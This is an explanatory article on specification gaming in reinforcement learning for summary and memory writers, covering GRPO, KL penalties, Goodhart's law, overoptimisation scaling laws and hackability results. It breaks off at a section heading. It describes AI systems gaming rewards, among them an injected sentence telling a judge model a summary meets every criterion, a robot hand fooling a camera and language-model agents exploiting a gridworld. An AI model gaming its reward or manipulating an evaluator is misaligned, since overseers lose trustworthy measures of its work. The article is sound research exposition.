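# Specification gaming on memory and summarisation tasks in reinforcement learning

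## How a summary or memory writer is trained and scored

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when a machine-learning system earns a high score without the skill that its designers wanted the score to measure. It is a long-standing problem in reinforcement learning, a family of methods that scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model towards those that scored well. A model that summarises a text, or keeps notes while working through one, should record what somebody will need later, but no formula measures that directly. Designers therefore train the model on a substitute that a computer can calculate many thousands of times, such as the overlap between a summary's words and those of a human-written summary, or the share of questions that a second model answers correctly from the notes.

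A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A coding agent, a language model that runs commands and reads the results, can exceed this limit on a job that takes hundreds of steps. A common remedy is compaction, in which the agent writes a summary of its history, the surrounding software removes most of that history, and the agent continues from the summary. Some developers now train models to do this instead of only prompting them. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) presented a coding model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows by compaction. Cassano and Rush's *Training Composer for longer horizons* describes similar training for the Cursor editor's coding model, and *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its training method was used on the open model GLM-5.2.

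### Reinforcement learning in outline

The model being trained is called the policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible output for a given input. A language model computes these probabilities one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and software draws each token at random according to them, so the same document can yield many different summaries. During training, the policy produces several different outputs, an evaluator gives each a numerical score called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This procedure doesn't require an example of a correct summary.

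A reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a difficult document and poor for an easy one, so the update needs a standard of comparison. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, takes the standard from the policy's own attempts. The policy writes a group of G outputs for the same input, and the evaluator gives them the rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of output i is then

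Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Suppose that four summaries of one document earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update pushes the policy towards the first summary and away from the last, and the two in the middle contribute nothing. A group in which every output earns the same reward contributes nothing either, however good or bad the outputs are.

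*DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs per question and gave every token in an output the same advantage. If a model trained this way writes a summary with nine useful sentences and one false one, and the summary scores above its group's average, the update reinforces the false sentence along with the rest.

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward and compares each output's actual reward with that estimate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves computer memory by omitting this network. In both algorithms, the reward is the policy's only source of information about the quality of its outputs.

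Many training runs also include a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts with the reward

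R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the post, y the summary, r the evaluator's score, π the policy, π₀ the starting model and β a weight that the designers choose. If training has made a summary 100 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with β at 0.05 the summary loses 0.23 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues include the term to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those they trained the evaluator on. The evaluator is a learned model, and its scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text.

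GRPO usually subtracts the KL penalty in the training objective rather than from the reward. Some memory projects omit the penalty. *Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025), for example, dropped it so that the policy would explore more freely. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not whether its output is true or complete. A small change in behaviour that exploits the score may therefore increase the penalty very little.

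### Summarising a text and keeping a memory

In a summarisation task, the writer, meaning the policy that produces the text, has access to the whole source. Stiennon and colleagues asked for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens and defined quality by how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary.

In a memory task the writer never sees the whole source. The text arrives in pieces, or chunks, and the writer revises its notes after each one. Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, write the process as

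mₜ ~ π(· | mₜ₋₁, cₜ), with m₀ empty and |mₜ| ≤ B

The policy samples the new memory mₜ given the previous memory mₜ₋₁ and the current chunk cₜ. The memory starts empty and may never exceed B tokens. Later steps get information about earlier chunks only through this memory, so a fact that the writer drops at chunk 3 is unavailable at chunk 30 unless the source repeats it.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a simple version of this loop in *MemAgent*. Their model reads a document in chunks of 5,000 tokens, overwrites a 1,024-token memory after each chunk, and then answers a question using only the question and the memory. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. They compute the advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, and apply it to the answer and every earlier memory revision. A careful revision therefore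 becomes less likely when the final answer is wrong for an unrelated reason.

Even so, the training worked well when judged by correct answers. On synthetic question-answering documents, the larger trained model scored 80.5% at 7,000 tokens and 71.1% at 3.5 million, far longer than the documents it had trained on. A right-or-wrong reward is crude, but it can produce a memory that a model can use to answer questions.

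The writer in that experiment has the question while it reads, so it can discard everything irrelevant. Wang and colleagues withhold the questions until the memory is finished, so their writer must keep whatever someone might ask about. This task is harder and less well defined, and it is closer to ordinary note-taking.

Compaction by a coding agent is also a memory task. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) formalises a version in which the software keeps the task instruction and the most recent steps, and replaces everything between them with a summary. The next compaction summarises that summary together with the newer steps. The agent writes these summaries and later acts on them. The usual reward is success on the final task, which Jiang and colleagues regard as only indirect supervision for any one summary, because many later actions also affect the outcome.

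### Writer, reader and judge

The reader is the model or person that must answer or act from the written text without access to the source. A judge is a model or person that grades a text or an answer. Unlike the reader, a judge of a summary normally has the source. An evaluator is anything that turns the written text into a reward, whether a formula, a judge or a reader with an answer key.

Projects fill these roles in different ways. Stiennon and colleagues hired people to choose the better of two summaries of a post, then trained a reward model to predict their choices and used its output as the reward. No reader took part, so the people choosing had to imagine one. Yu and colleagues use a single model as both writer and reader, and check its answer with a fixed rule. Tang and colleagues train a writer with 8 billion parameters, keep the weights of a separate 14-billion-parameter reader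 fixed, and use a scoring function to compare the reader's output with human annotations.

All the projects above are meant to train much the same skill, which is selecting and preserving the information that a later reader needs. Each uses a different proxy reward, the measurable score that training maximises in place of that skill.

### A running example

In an example setup, a writer processes a report of 40 chunks with 1,024 tokens each, about 41,000 tokens in all. It reads one chunk at a time and keeps a memory of at most 256 tokens, or one token for every 160 in the report. After the last chunk, a reader without access to the report uses the memory to answer ten questions that the writer has never seen. The proxy reward is the share of answers that are right according to an answer key. The chunk and memory sizes are those of Tang and colleagues, but their reader also sees the current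 chunk.

A designer could measure several things in this set-up.

| Quantity | How to obtain it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | Count the reader's right answers | Facts that no question covers; answers the reader knew or guessed without the memory |
| Gain over the no-memory score | Subtract the reader's accuracy when it has no memory at all | Facts that no question covers; how other readers would fare |
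| Length | Count the memory's tokens | Which facts the tokens hold |
| Word overlap | Compare the memory with human-written notes | Truth: a wrong date may change a single word |
| Judge's rating | Have a model or person grade the memory against the report | Whatever the judge overlooks, or likes for its style |
| Valid format | Check that each memory operation runs without error | The content |
| Match with full-source behaviour | Compare the reader's responses from the memory with its responses from the report | Mistakes that the reader makes even with the report |

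A reader can get most of its score without the memory. Tang and colleagues tested their readers on finding and grouping mentions of methods, datasets and similar items in scientific papers. Their 14-billion-parameter reader scored 40.0 out of 100 from the current chunk alone and 51.3 with the trained writer's memory. The memory added only 11.3 points, which someone who saw only the 51.3 could greatly overestimate.

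Length is the easiest quantity to measure, but a writer can score well on it without preserving anything. Wang and colleagues include a compression reward of one minus the ratio of the memory's length to the source's length. In the running example, a full memory of 256 tokens would earn 0.994 and an empty one would earn 1. Wang and colleagues add this reward to three others: answer accuracy, correctly formed memory operations, and a judge model's verdict on whether each operation is valid. The accuracy reward should easily outweigh the empty memory's slight advantage in this example. The sum covers more of what the designers want than any single reward does, but it also lets gains on one reward offset losses on another, at a rate that depends on weights the designers have to tune.

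Human judgement can also be unreliable. Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier project, hired labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers found fairly poor. The researchers responded with detailed instructions and regular feedback, after which labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Much of the remaining disagreement is probably about what makes a summary good, and better instructions would not remove it.

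### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Any quantity in the table may be informative while a designer only observes it, but become misleading once training optimises it. The classic statement of this danger comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy that a pattern that has held in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) cites the sentence from a 1984 text, alongside the later and more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper gives the example of an exam, where marks normally go with knowledge of the subject, but a student under enough pressure to do well may cheat and get higher marks without learning more.

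In the running example, if one untrained writer's memories lead to more right answers than another's, it is very likely the better note-taker, because neither has had a chance to adapt to the questions. Training gives a writer that chance. Suppose the questions written for the training reports ask mostly for names, dates and sums of money. Memories that collect these details from every chunk, and drop the reasons and reservations around them, will score above their group's average, and the updates will make such memories more common. Accuracy will rise, but a person who later wants to know why the auditors objected to the accounts won't find the reason in the memory.

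The scoring rule is only partly responsible for this result. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, use "specification" for everything the designer supplies, including the environment, the training algorithm and the reward function, and "misspecification" for the gap between what the designer intended and what they implemented. In the example, the specification includes the choice of reader, the 256-token limit and the ten questions, and the fault was in the questions. In specification gaming, the policy exploits such a gap to earn a high proxy reward without the intended skill. A shortcut is a particular behaviour that does this, such as harvesting dates. Neither term implies an intention to deceive, since the training updates favour whatever scored above average.

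Gaming can follow Goodhart's law, which Karwowski and colleagues use to mean that optimising a proxy first improves the real objective and later harms it. Training past that turning point is over-optimisation. A writer can also find a shortcut at the start of training and never improve on the real objective.

Gaming is hard to recognise from the reward, which is high whether or not the writer is gaming it. It is also hard to recognise from the text, because a memory made of clipped abbreviations may look bad but serve its reader well, while a fluent one may omit much of what the reader needs. To establish that a writer is gaming its reward, a designer needs to show that it does badly on a second measurement that training did not optimise, such as accuracy on questions of a different kind.

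## How optimisation finds the cheaper route

Designers can check a proxy reward before training by sampling summaries, scoring them and confirming that the better ones score higher. This check misses outputs that the starting policy rarely writes. If one of these outputs scores high despite its low quality, training makes it common and the score stops tracking quality.

### Three summaries and one score

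Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a numerical example in which a model can produce only three outputs. Gans does not specify their content, so suppose they are summaries of an auditor's report: a careful one, a vague one, and a bare list of dates and sums of money.

| Summary | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
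| Careful | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Vague | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| List | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as the density of figures in the text. The list scores the maximum of 1.0 on that feature, so it receives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64. The careful summary scores only 0.2 on the feature and receives 0.62. The correlation between proxy reward and true quality under the starting probabilities is still 0.88, because the list makes up only one output in fifty.

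The simplest way to optimise against this reward is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. The list wins whenever it appears at all, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The vague summary wins only if every draw is vague, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. The careful summary wins in all other cases, with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. Expected true quality is therefore

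Q(n) = 0.9 · (0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6 · 0.49ⁿ + 0.4 · (1 − 0.98ⁿ)
= 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 · 0.49ⁿ

With n = 1 this is 0.4 + 0.490 − 0.147 = 0.743. With n = 4 it is 0.4 + 0.461 − 0.017 = 0.844, and with n = 100 it is 0.4 + 0.066 − 0.000 = 0.466.

| Draws (n) | Careful wins | Vague wins | List wins | Expected proxy reward | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
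| 2 | 72% | 24% | 4% | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 82% | under 1% | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 20 | 67% | under 1% | 33% | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 13% | under 1% | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

When the number of draws, n, is four or fewer, selection mostly replaces vague summaries with careful ones. After that, hardly any vague summaries remain, and selection mostly replaces careful summaries with lists. From n = 19 onwards, true quality is lower than with no selection. The proxy reward rises throughout, but between n = 4 and n = 100 it rises by just 0.024 while true quality falls by 0.378.

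Gans's own calculation uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead of best-of-n sampling. The policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀ is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

so each output keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward r. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. With Gans's numbers, β = 0.05 gives an expected quality of 0.86, β = 0.005 gives 0.55, and quality approaches 0.4 as β approaches zero. The penalty can therefore produce a good result, but only if the designer chooses a suitable weight, and the proxy reward alone doesn't reveal which weights are suitable.

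GRPO, the group-based algorithm that many memory projects use, can enlarge the list's small lead. In a group of two careful and two vague summaries, the careful ones have an advantage of +1 and the vague ones −1. Once the vague summaries have disappeared, a typical mixed group might hold three careful summaries with a reward of 0.62 and one list with a reward of 0.64. The list then has an advantage of +1.73 and each careful summary −0.58. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns a reward difference of 0.02 into a strong training signal against the best summaries. Without that division, as in the variant that Yu and colleagues use for MemAgent, the advantages would be only +0.015 and −0.005.

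### The same rise and fall in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI looked for this pattern in language models. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

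The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described it as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. a governs the early gains, and b governs how quickly further movement erodes them. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n sampling and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n sampling and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

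Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas to data rather than deriving them from a theory, but the one for best-of-n sampling, chosen using samples of up to n = 1,000, went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. The size of the policy made little difference to over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

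In their reinforcement-learning runs, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Policies at a given KL divergence had about the same gold score whether or not the run used a penalty. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling does for a similar gain, which makes KL divergence a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

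*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require a separate reward model. Correcting for length in the training objective did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

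The other extension concerns the amount of data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Allowing more divergence helps only until K reaches about log M, after which the data are the limit. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, and one in log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment barely separates the two. Both imply slow progress: 500 times as many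 comparisons raise √log M by only 40%. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a direct calculation of the KL-penalised optimum, so the formula still needs a test in an actual reinforcement-learning run.

Both experiments use a gold model's score as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues note that this omits another source of error, the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

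A score can diverge from the goal it is meant to measure through several mechanisms, only some of which lower quality. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from imperfect correlation, such as noise in the score. Suppose that tired labellers sometimes prefer the worse of two summaries, so that a reward model trained on their choices gives each summary its true quality plus a random error. The highest-scoring summary out of a hundred is probably good, but it has probably also benefited from a lucky error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, then

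expected quality = average + (score − average) · V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where V_q is the variance of quality and V_e that of the errors. With equal variances, a summary that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Quality still rises with the score, however, so Gao and colleagues conclude that noise of this kind cannot by itself explain the fall in their curves.

Other kinds of noise can do more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a score depends on how often the score differs greatly from the goal. They call the law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful, and long-tailed discrepancies make harm more likely. A reward model that is slightly wrong about every summary may therefore be safer than one that is nearly always right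 but occasionally gives a terrible summary a very high score.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outside the range in which the correlation held. Among summaries of 20 to 40 words, the longer ones may contain more of the source's facts, so a reward model may learn to score longer summaries higher. A policy that then writes 400-word summaries will produce padding. Gao and colleagues give a similar example about answer length, and they expect this mechanism to cause most of the decline in their gold scores. *Embedded Agency* describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases.

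*Causal* Goodhart occurs when score and quality correlate only because something else causes both. A person who has read a report closely tends to write a summary that is accurate and also mentions many names. A score based on the number of names will then correlate with accuracy in human-written summaries, but a policy won't make its summaries more accurate by adding names. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the general case, in which intervening on the proxy may not affect the goal. Unlike padding, this problem can arise even when a summary contains a normal number of names.

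*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent that tries to manipulate the measure. For example, a summary might include a sentence telling the judge model that the text meets every grading criterion. Gao and colleagues thought that their models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists manipulation of the judge as one of the main classes of reward hacking.

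A single shortcut can involve more than one mechanism. The list in Gans's example scores well partly because its figures do not improve quality, and it does damage because optimisation makes a rare output common.

### Proxies that are safe for every policy

A designer would ideally choose a proxy that training could never exploit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected value while lowering the expected true reward, and hackable otherwise.

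They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. A constant proxy never misleads the agent but gives it nothing to learn from. Aouad and colleagues summarise the result as requiring any non-trivial unhackable proxy to rank policies in the same order as the true reward. A designer who could specify such a proxy would not need a substitute for the true reward.

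This severity arises because expected reward is a weighted average, so it is linear in how often the policy does each thing. Suppose that a new proxy gives the careful summary 0.9, the vague one 0.8 and the list 0.4. It ranks all three in the right order and overvalues only the vague one, whose quality is 0.6. A policy that writes careful summaries half the time and lists the other half has an expected proxy reward of 0.65 and an expected quality of 0.65. Switching to only vague summaries raises the proxy reward to 0.8 but lowers quality to 0.6. The proxy and true quality are therefore a hackable pair, even though they rank the three summaries in the same order.

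Yet a policy that fully maximises this new proxy would always write the careful summary, which is the best possible result. The definition covers every possible change of policy, including those training would never make. Skalse and colleagues also show that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist if the designer considers only deterministic policies, or any finite set of stochastic ones. Language models are stochastic and training can move them by very small steps, so the stricter result applies to them. Under that result a harmful change exists, but a given training run may not make it.

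### A geometric account and a stopping rule

Karwowski and colleagues explain when training does make such a change. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is linear on this solid, so the proxy and the true reward each correspond to a direction, and the angle between these directions measures how much the two rewards differ.

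Training roughly follows the steepest route uphill on the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90° and the starting policy lies inside the solid, the first stretch also improves the true reward. When the route reaches a face, it turns and continues along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward. Each further face forces another turn, with the same risk.

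In Gans's example the policy acts only once, so the solid is a flat triangle with one summary at each corner. The steepest route takes probability from vague summaries and gives 40% of it to careful ones and 60% to lists. Expected quality stays at 0.743 along this route because the angle is exactly 90°. The route reaches an edge when no vague summaries remain, with 69% careful summaries and 31% lists. From there it can raise the proxy only by replacing careful summaries with lists, which lowers quality to 0.4.

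Best-of-n sampling did better at first because it rarely draws a list. The geometric angle between two rewards doesn't depend on how probable each output is under the starting policy, so the rewards can have a correlation of 0.88 on that policy's outputs and still be at a right angle.

Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping rule from this picture. The designer supplies θ, an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops as soon as

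(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) · ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the steepest slope that the proxy would have if there were no faces in the way. If the bound is correct, no true reward within that angle will have started to fall. In the example, the proxy rises by 0.123 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 0.014 along the edge. The rule therefore stops training at the edge for any assumed angle between about 7° and 90°. This avoids the fall to 0.4, but it also misses the corner where every summary is careful and quality is 0.9.

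Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random decision problems. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is also hard to apply to a language model, because the designer must estimate an occupancy measure over a vast number of texts and the angle between the proxy and a true reward that nobody can write down. The more practical lesson is to distrust small proxy gains that require large changes in behaviour.

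### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider Skalse and colleagues' condition too restrictive to describe the proxies people actually use. Their definitions depend on a base policy, which for a language model is usually the model before reinforcement learning. A correlated proxy is a reward that has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

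This definition excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1, and gives a threshold for failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it as the less strict of the two definitions. Gans's example satisfies it because ρ is 0.88 and the policy that maximises the proxy has a quality of 0.4, compared with 0.743 at the start. But the definition does not count a writer as hacking if it improves slightly by taking a shortcut, even if an honest writer would have improved far more. This is a serious omission for a memory writer, because the starting memory may be so poor that almost any change would improve it.

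Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [G_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

G_true and G_proxy are the gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. It grows very quickly when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely did. A policy that always writes the careful summary has a χ² of 1.04, and one that always writes the list has a χ² of 49. The corresponding KL divergences, 0.71 and 3.91, differ much less.

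The bound guarantees that always writing the careful summary improves quality by at least 0.55 standard deviations, and the actual improvement is 1.0. The bound gives no useful guarantee for the list. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². With the weight they recommend on theoretical grounds, the careful policy scores 0.586 in this example, the starting policy 0.552 and the list policy 0.404, so the penalty reverses the proxy's ranking of the list above the careful summary.

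Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments and reported the best setting of each. In the language-model experiment, a larger reward model again supplied the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so it is weak evidence that the new χ² penalty works better. They also found that a policy could hack the larger reward model with enough optimisation, which is a reason for caution about any gold score.

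The case for measuring occupancy is stronger in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a KL penalty on individual actions failed to improve on the base policy, while a χ² penalty on occupancy cut its losses by about a third. Small changes to each dose added up to glucose levels that the base policy rarely produced. A memory writer may face the same problem, because each revision becomes the input to the next. Forty slightly unusual revisions could lead to a memory that the starting policy would almost never write. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a memory writer, so this is a plausible extension of their result.

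### What makes a route cheap

These results help explain which shortcuts a training run is likely to find. A shortcut that is easy for a human to describe may be hard for the optimiser to reach, and vice versa.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already sometimes produces. If an output has a probability of 2%, there is a 73% chance that it appears at least once in a group of 64 summaries, the number that *DeepSeekMath* drew per question. If its probability is one in ten thousand, the chance is 0.6%. Starting frequency also matters in the KL-penalised formula. The list starts out 24.5 times rarer than the careful summary and scores 0.02 higher, so it becomes the more common of the two only when β falls below 0.02 / log 24.5, or about 0.006. If the list scored 0.70 instead of 0.64, it would become more common at any β below 0.025. A starting policy that often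 writes lists therefore needs much less optimisation to end up writing only lists.

Reliable reward matters because the update favours behaviour that earns more on average. Suppose a memory writer records a useful fact at the first of 40 chunks and has a 98% chance of preserving it at each of the 39 later revisions. The fact reaches the reader only about 45% of the time, so the writer earns nothing for it in more than half of its attempts. A habit that takes effect at the last revision, such as adding a few likely answers, doesn't have to survive any later revisions. If it earns a little reward nearly every time, training can favour it over a better strategy that often fails because of what happens at other revisions.

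A behaviour is also easier to learn if it works on every input. Listing dates requires much the same change to the policy whatever the report is about, so updates from different reports reinforce one another. Recognising which of an auditor's objections will matter later requires knowledge of the particular case, and many reports in the training set may give no practice at it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* offers some indirect evidence that models tend to rely on simple features. Models with less capacity, whether in size or in permitted KL divergence, exaggerated features such as length more strongly.

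Wang, Tian and colleagues argue more broadly that a scalar reward necessarily gives the same score to many different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one that the checker accepts, and that optimisation favours whichever is easiest to produce. They present this as a hypothesis that unifies existing findings. It doesn't by itself predict which behaviour will be easiest in a particular task.

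### Whether gaming is inevitable

The formal results support a narrower claim than the same survey's description of reward hacking as "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". Skalse and colleagues show that practically every imperfect proxy permits some harmful change of policy, but a training run compares a limited number of policies and may never try that change. For example, four out of five runs in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments showed no rise and fall. Their percentage is weak evidence about language models, since it depends on the artificial environments and randomly generated rewards they chose. It also counts only falls after an initial improvement, which excludes a writer that games its score from the start.

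The amount of optimisation also matters. In Gans's example, selecting from four draws is beneficial, but selecting from a hundred with the same proxy is harmful. Gao and colleagues' policies likewise improved before they declined. A designer who could see true quality would stop near the peak, but the proxy reward does not show when the peak has passed. If the noise has few extreme errors, the result may be smaller gains than expected rather than a decline, as in the regressional case.

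A small change in the score can also change the outcome. If the list in Gans's example earned 0.61 instead of 0.64, the proxy would still wrongly rank it above the vague summary, which is better. But the careful summary would now have the highest reward of the three, and expected quality would rise towards 0.9 with every additional draw. Whether optimisation helps or harms this writer therefore depends on a difference of 0.03 in the score of an output that it produces one time in fifty. A designer who reads 20 sampled summaries before training has a two-in-three chance of not seeing that output.

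## Kinds of shortcut seen across reinforcement learning

Researchers were collecting examples of specification gaming well before language models began keeping their own notes. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, merged several collections into one public list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, and invited readers to submit more. She limited it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues compare such behaviour to a student copying a classmate's homework.

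The examples come from video games, robots, evolved creatures and, more recently, coding agents. A shortcut can exploit any of six parts of the training loop: the environment, the sensors or people that observe the agent, the rewards for partial progress, the information supplied with the task, the features of an output that raise its score, or the scoring process.

The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues instead uses four levels: surface features, the reasoning behind an answer, the evaluator, and the environment, which they take to include tests, tools and cameras. They expect exploitation to move up these levels as models become more capable. That order fits the history poorly, because in some of the oldest cases very simple agents exploited the environment.

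### Faults in the environment

Several early cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which optimise a score, like reinforcement learning, but do so by generating many designs, scoring them and producing variants of the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s. Sims wanted creatures that could swim, and he scored them by speed. His physics software calculated motion in small time steps, and its errors grew when a body part moved very fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly, gained energy from the errors and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

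A score can reward the wrong behaviour even when the physics is correct. When Sims wanted creatures that could move over land, some grew tall and rigid and reached a high speed by falling over instead of walking.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber met a similar problem in 2018 when they trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of a level of the video game Doom. The agent's reward was the time it survived, which was meant to teach it to dodge fireballs. Instead, it found a way of moving that kept the imitation monsters from firing at all. The trick is useless in the real game, where the monsters don't have this flaw. The same risk exists wherever a learned model stands in for something else during training, such as the future reader of a memory.

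### What the sensor or observer sees

If the reward depends on an observation, an agent can change the observation without changing the world as intended. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI and DeepMind, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using rewards based on people's judgements of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

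Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzle environments from 2017. Five of these environments calculate an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden score, which measures what the designers want. In one, the agent should water tomatoes. The observed reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered, and they all look watered to an agent standing on one particular square of the grid.

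GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41 in this environment. GPT-4.1-mini had a similar gap, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The gaps are consistent with the GPT models exploiting the square, but an agent that did so consistently could have earned an observed reward of about 55. The prompt also contained nothing about the goal, so some of their visits to the square may have been accidental.

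### Rewards for partial progress

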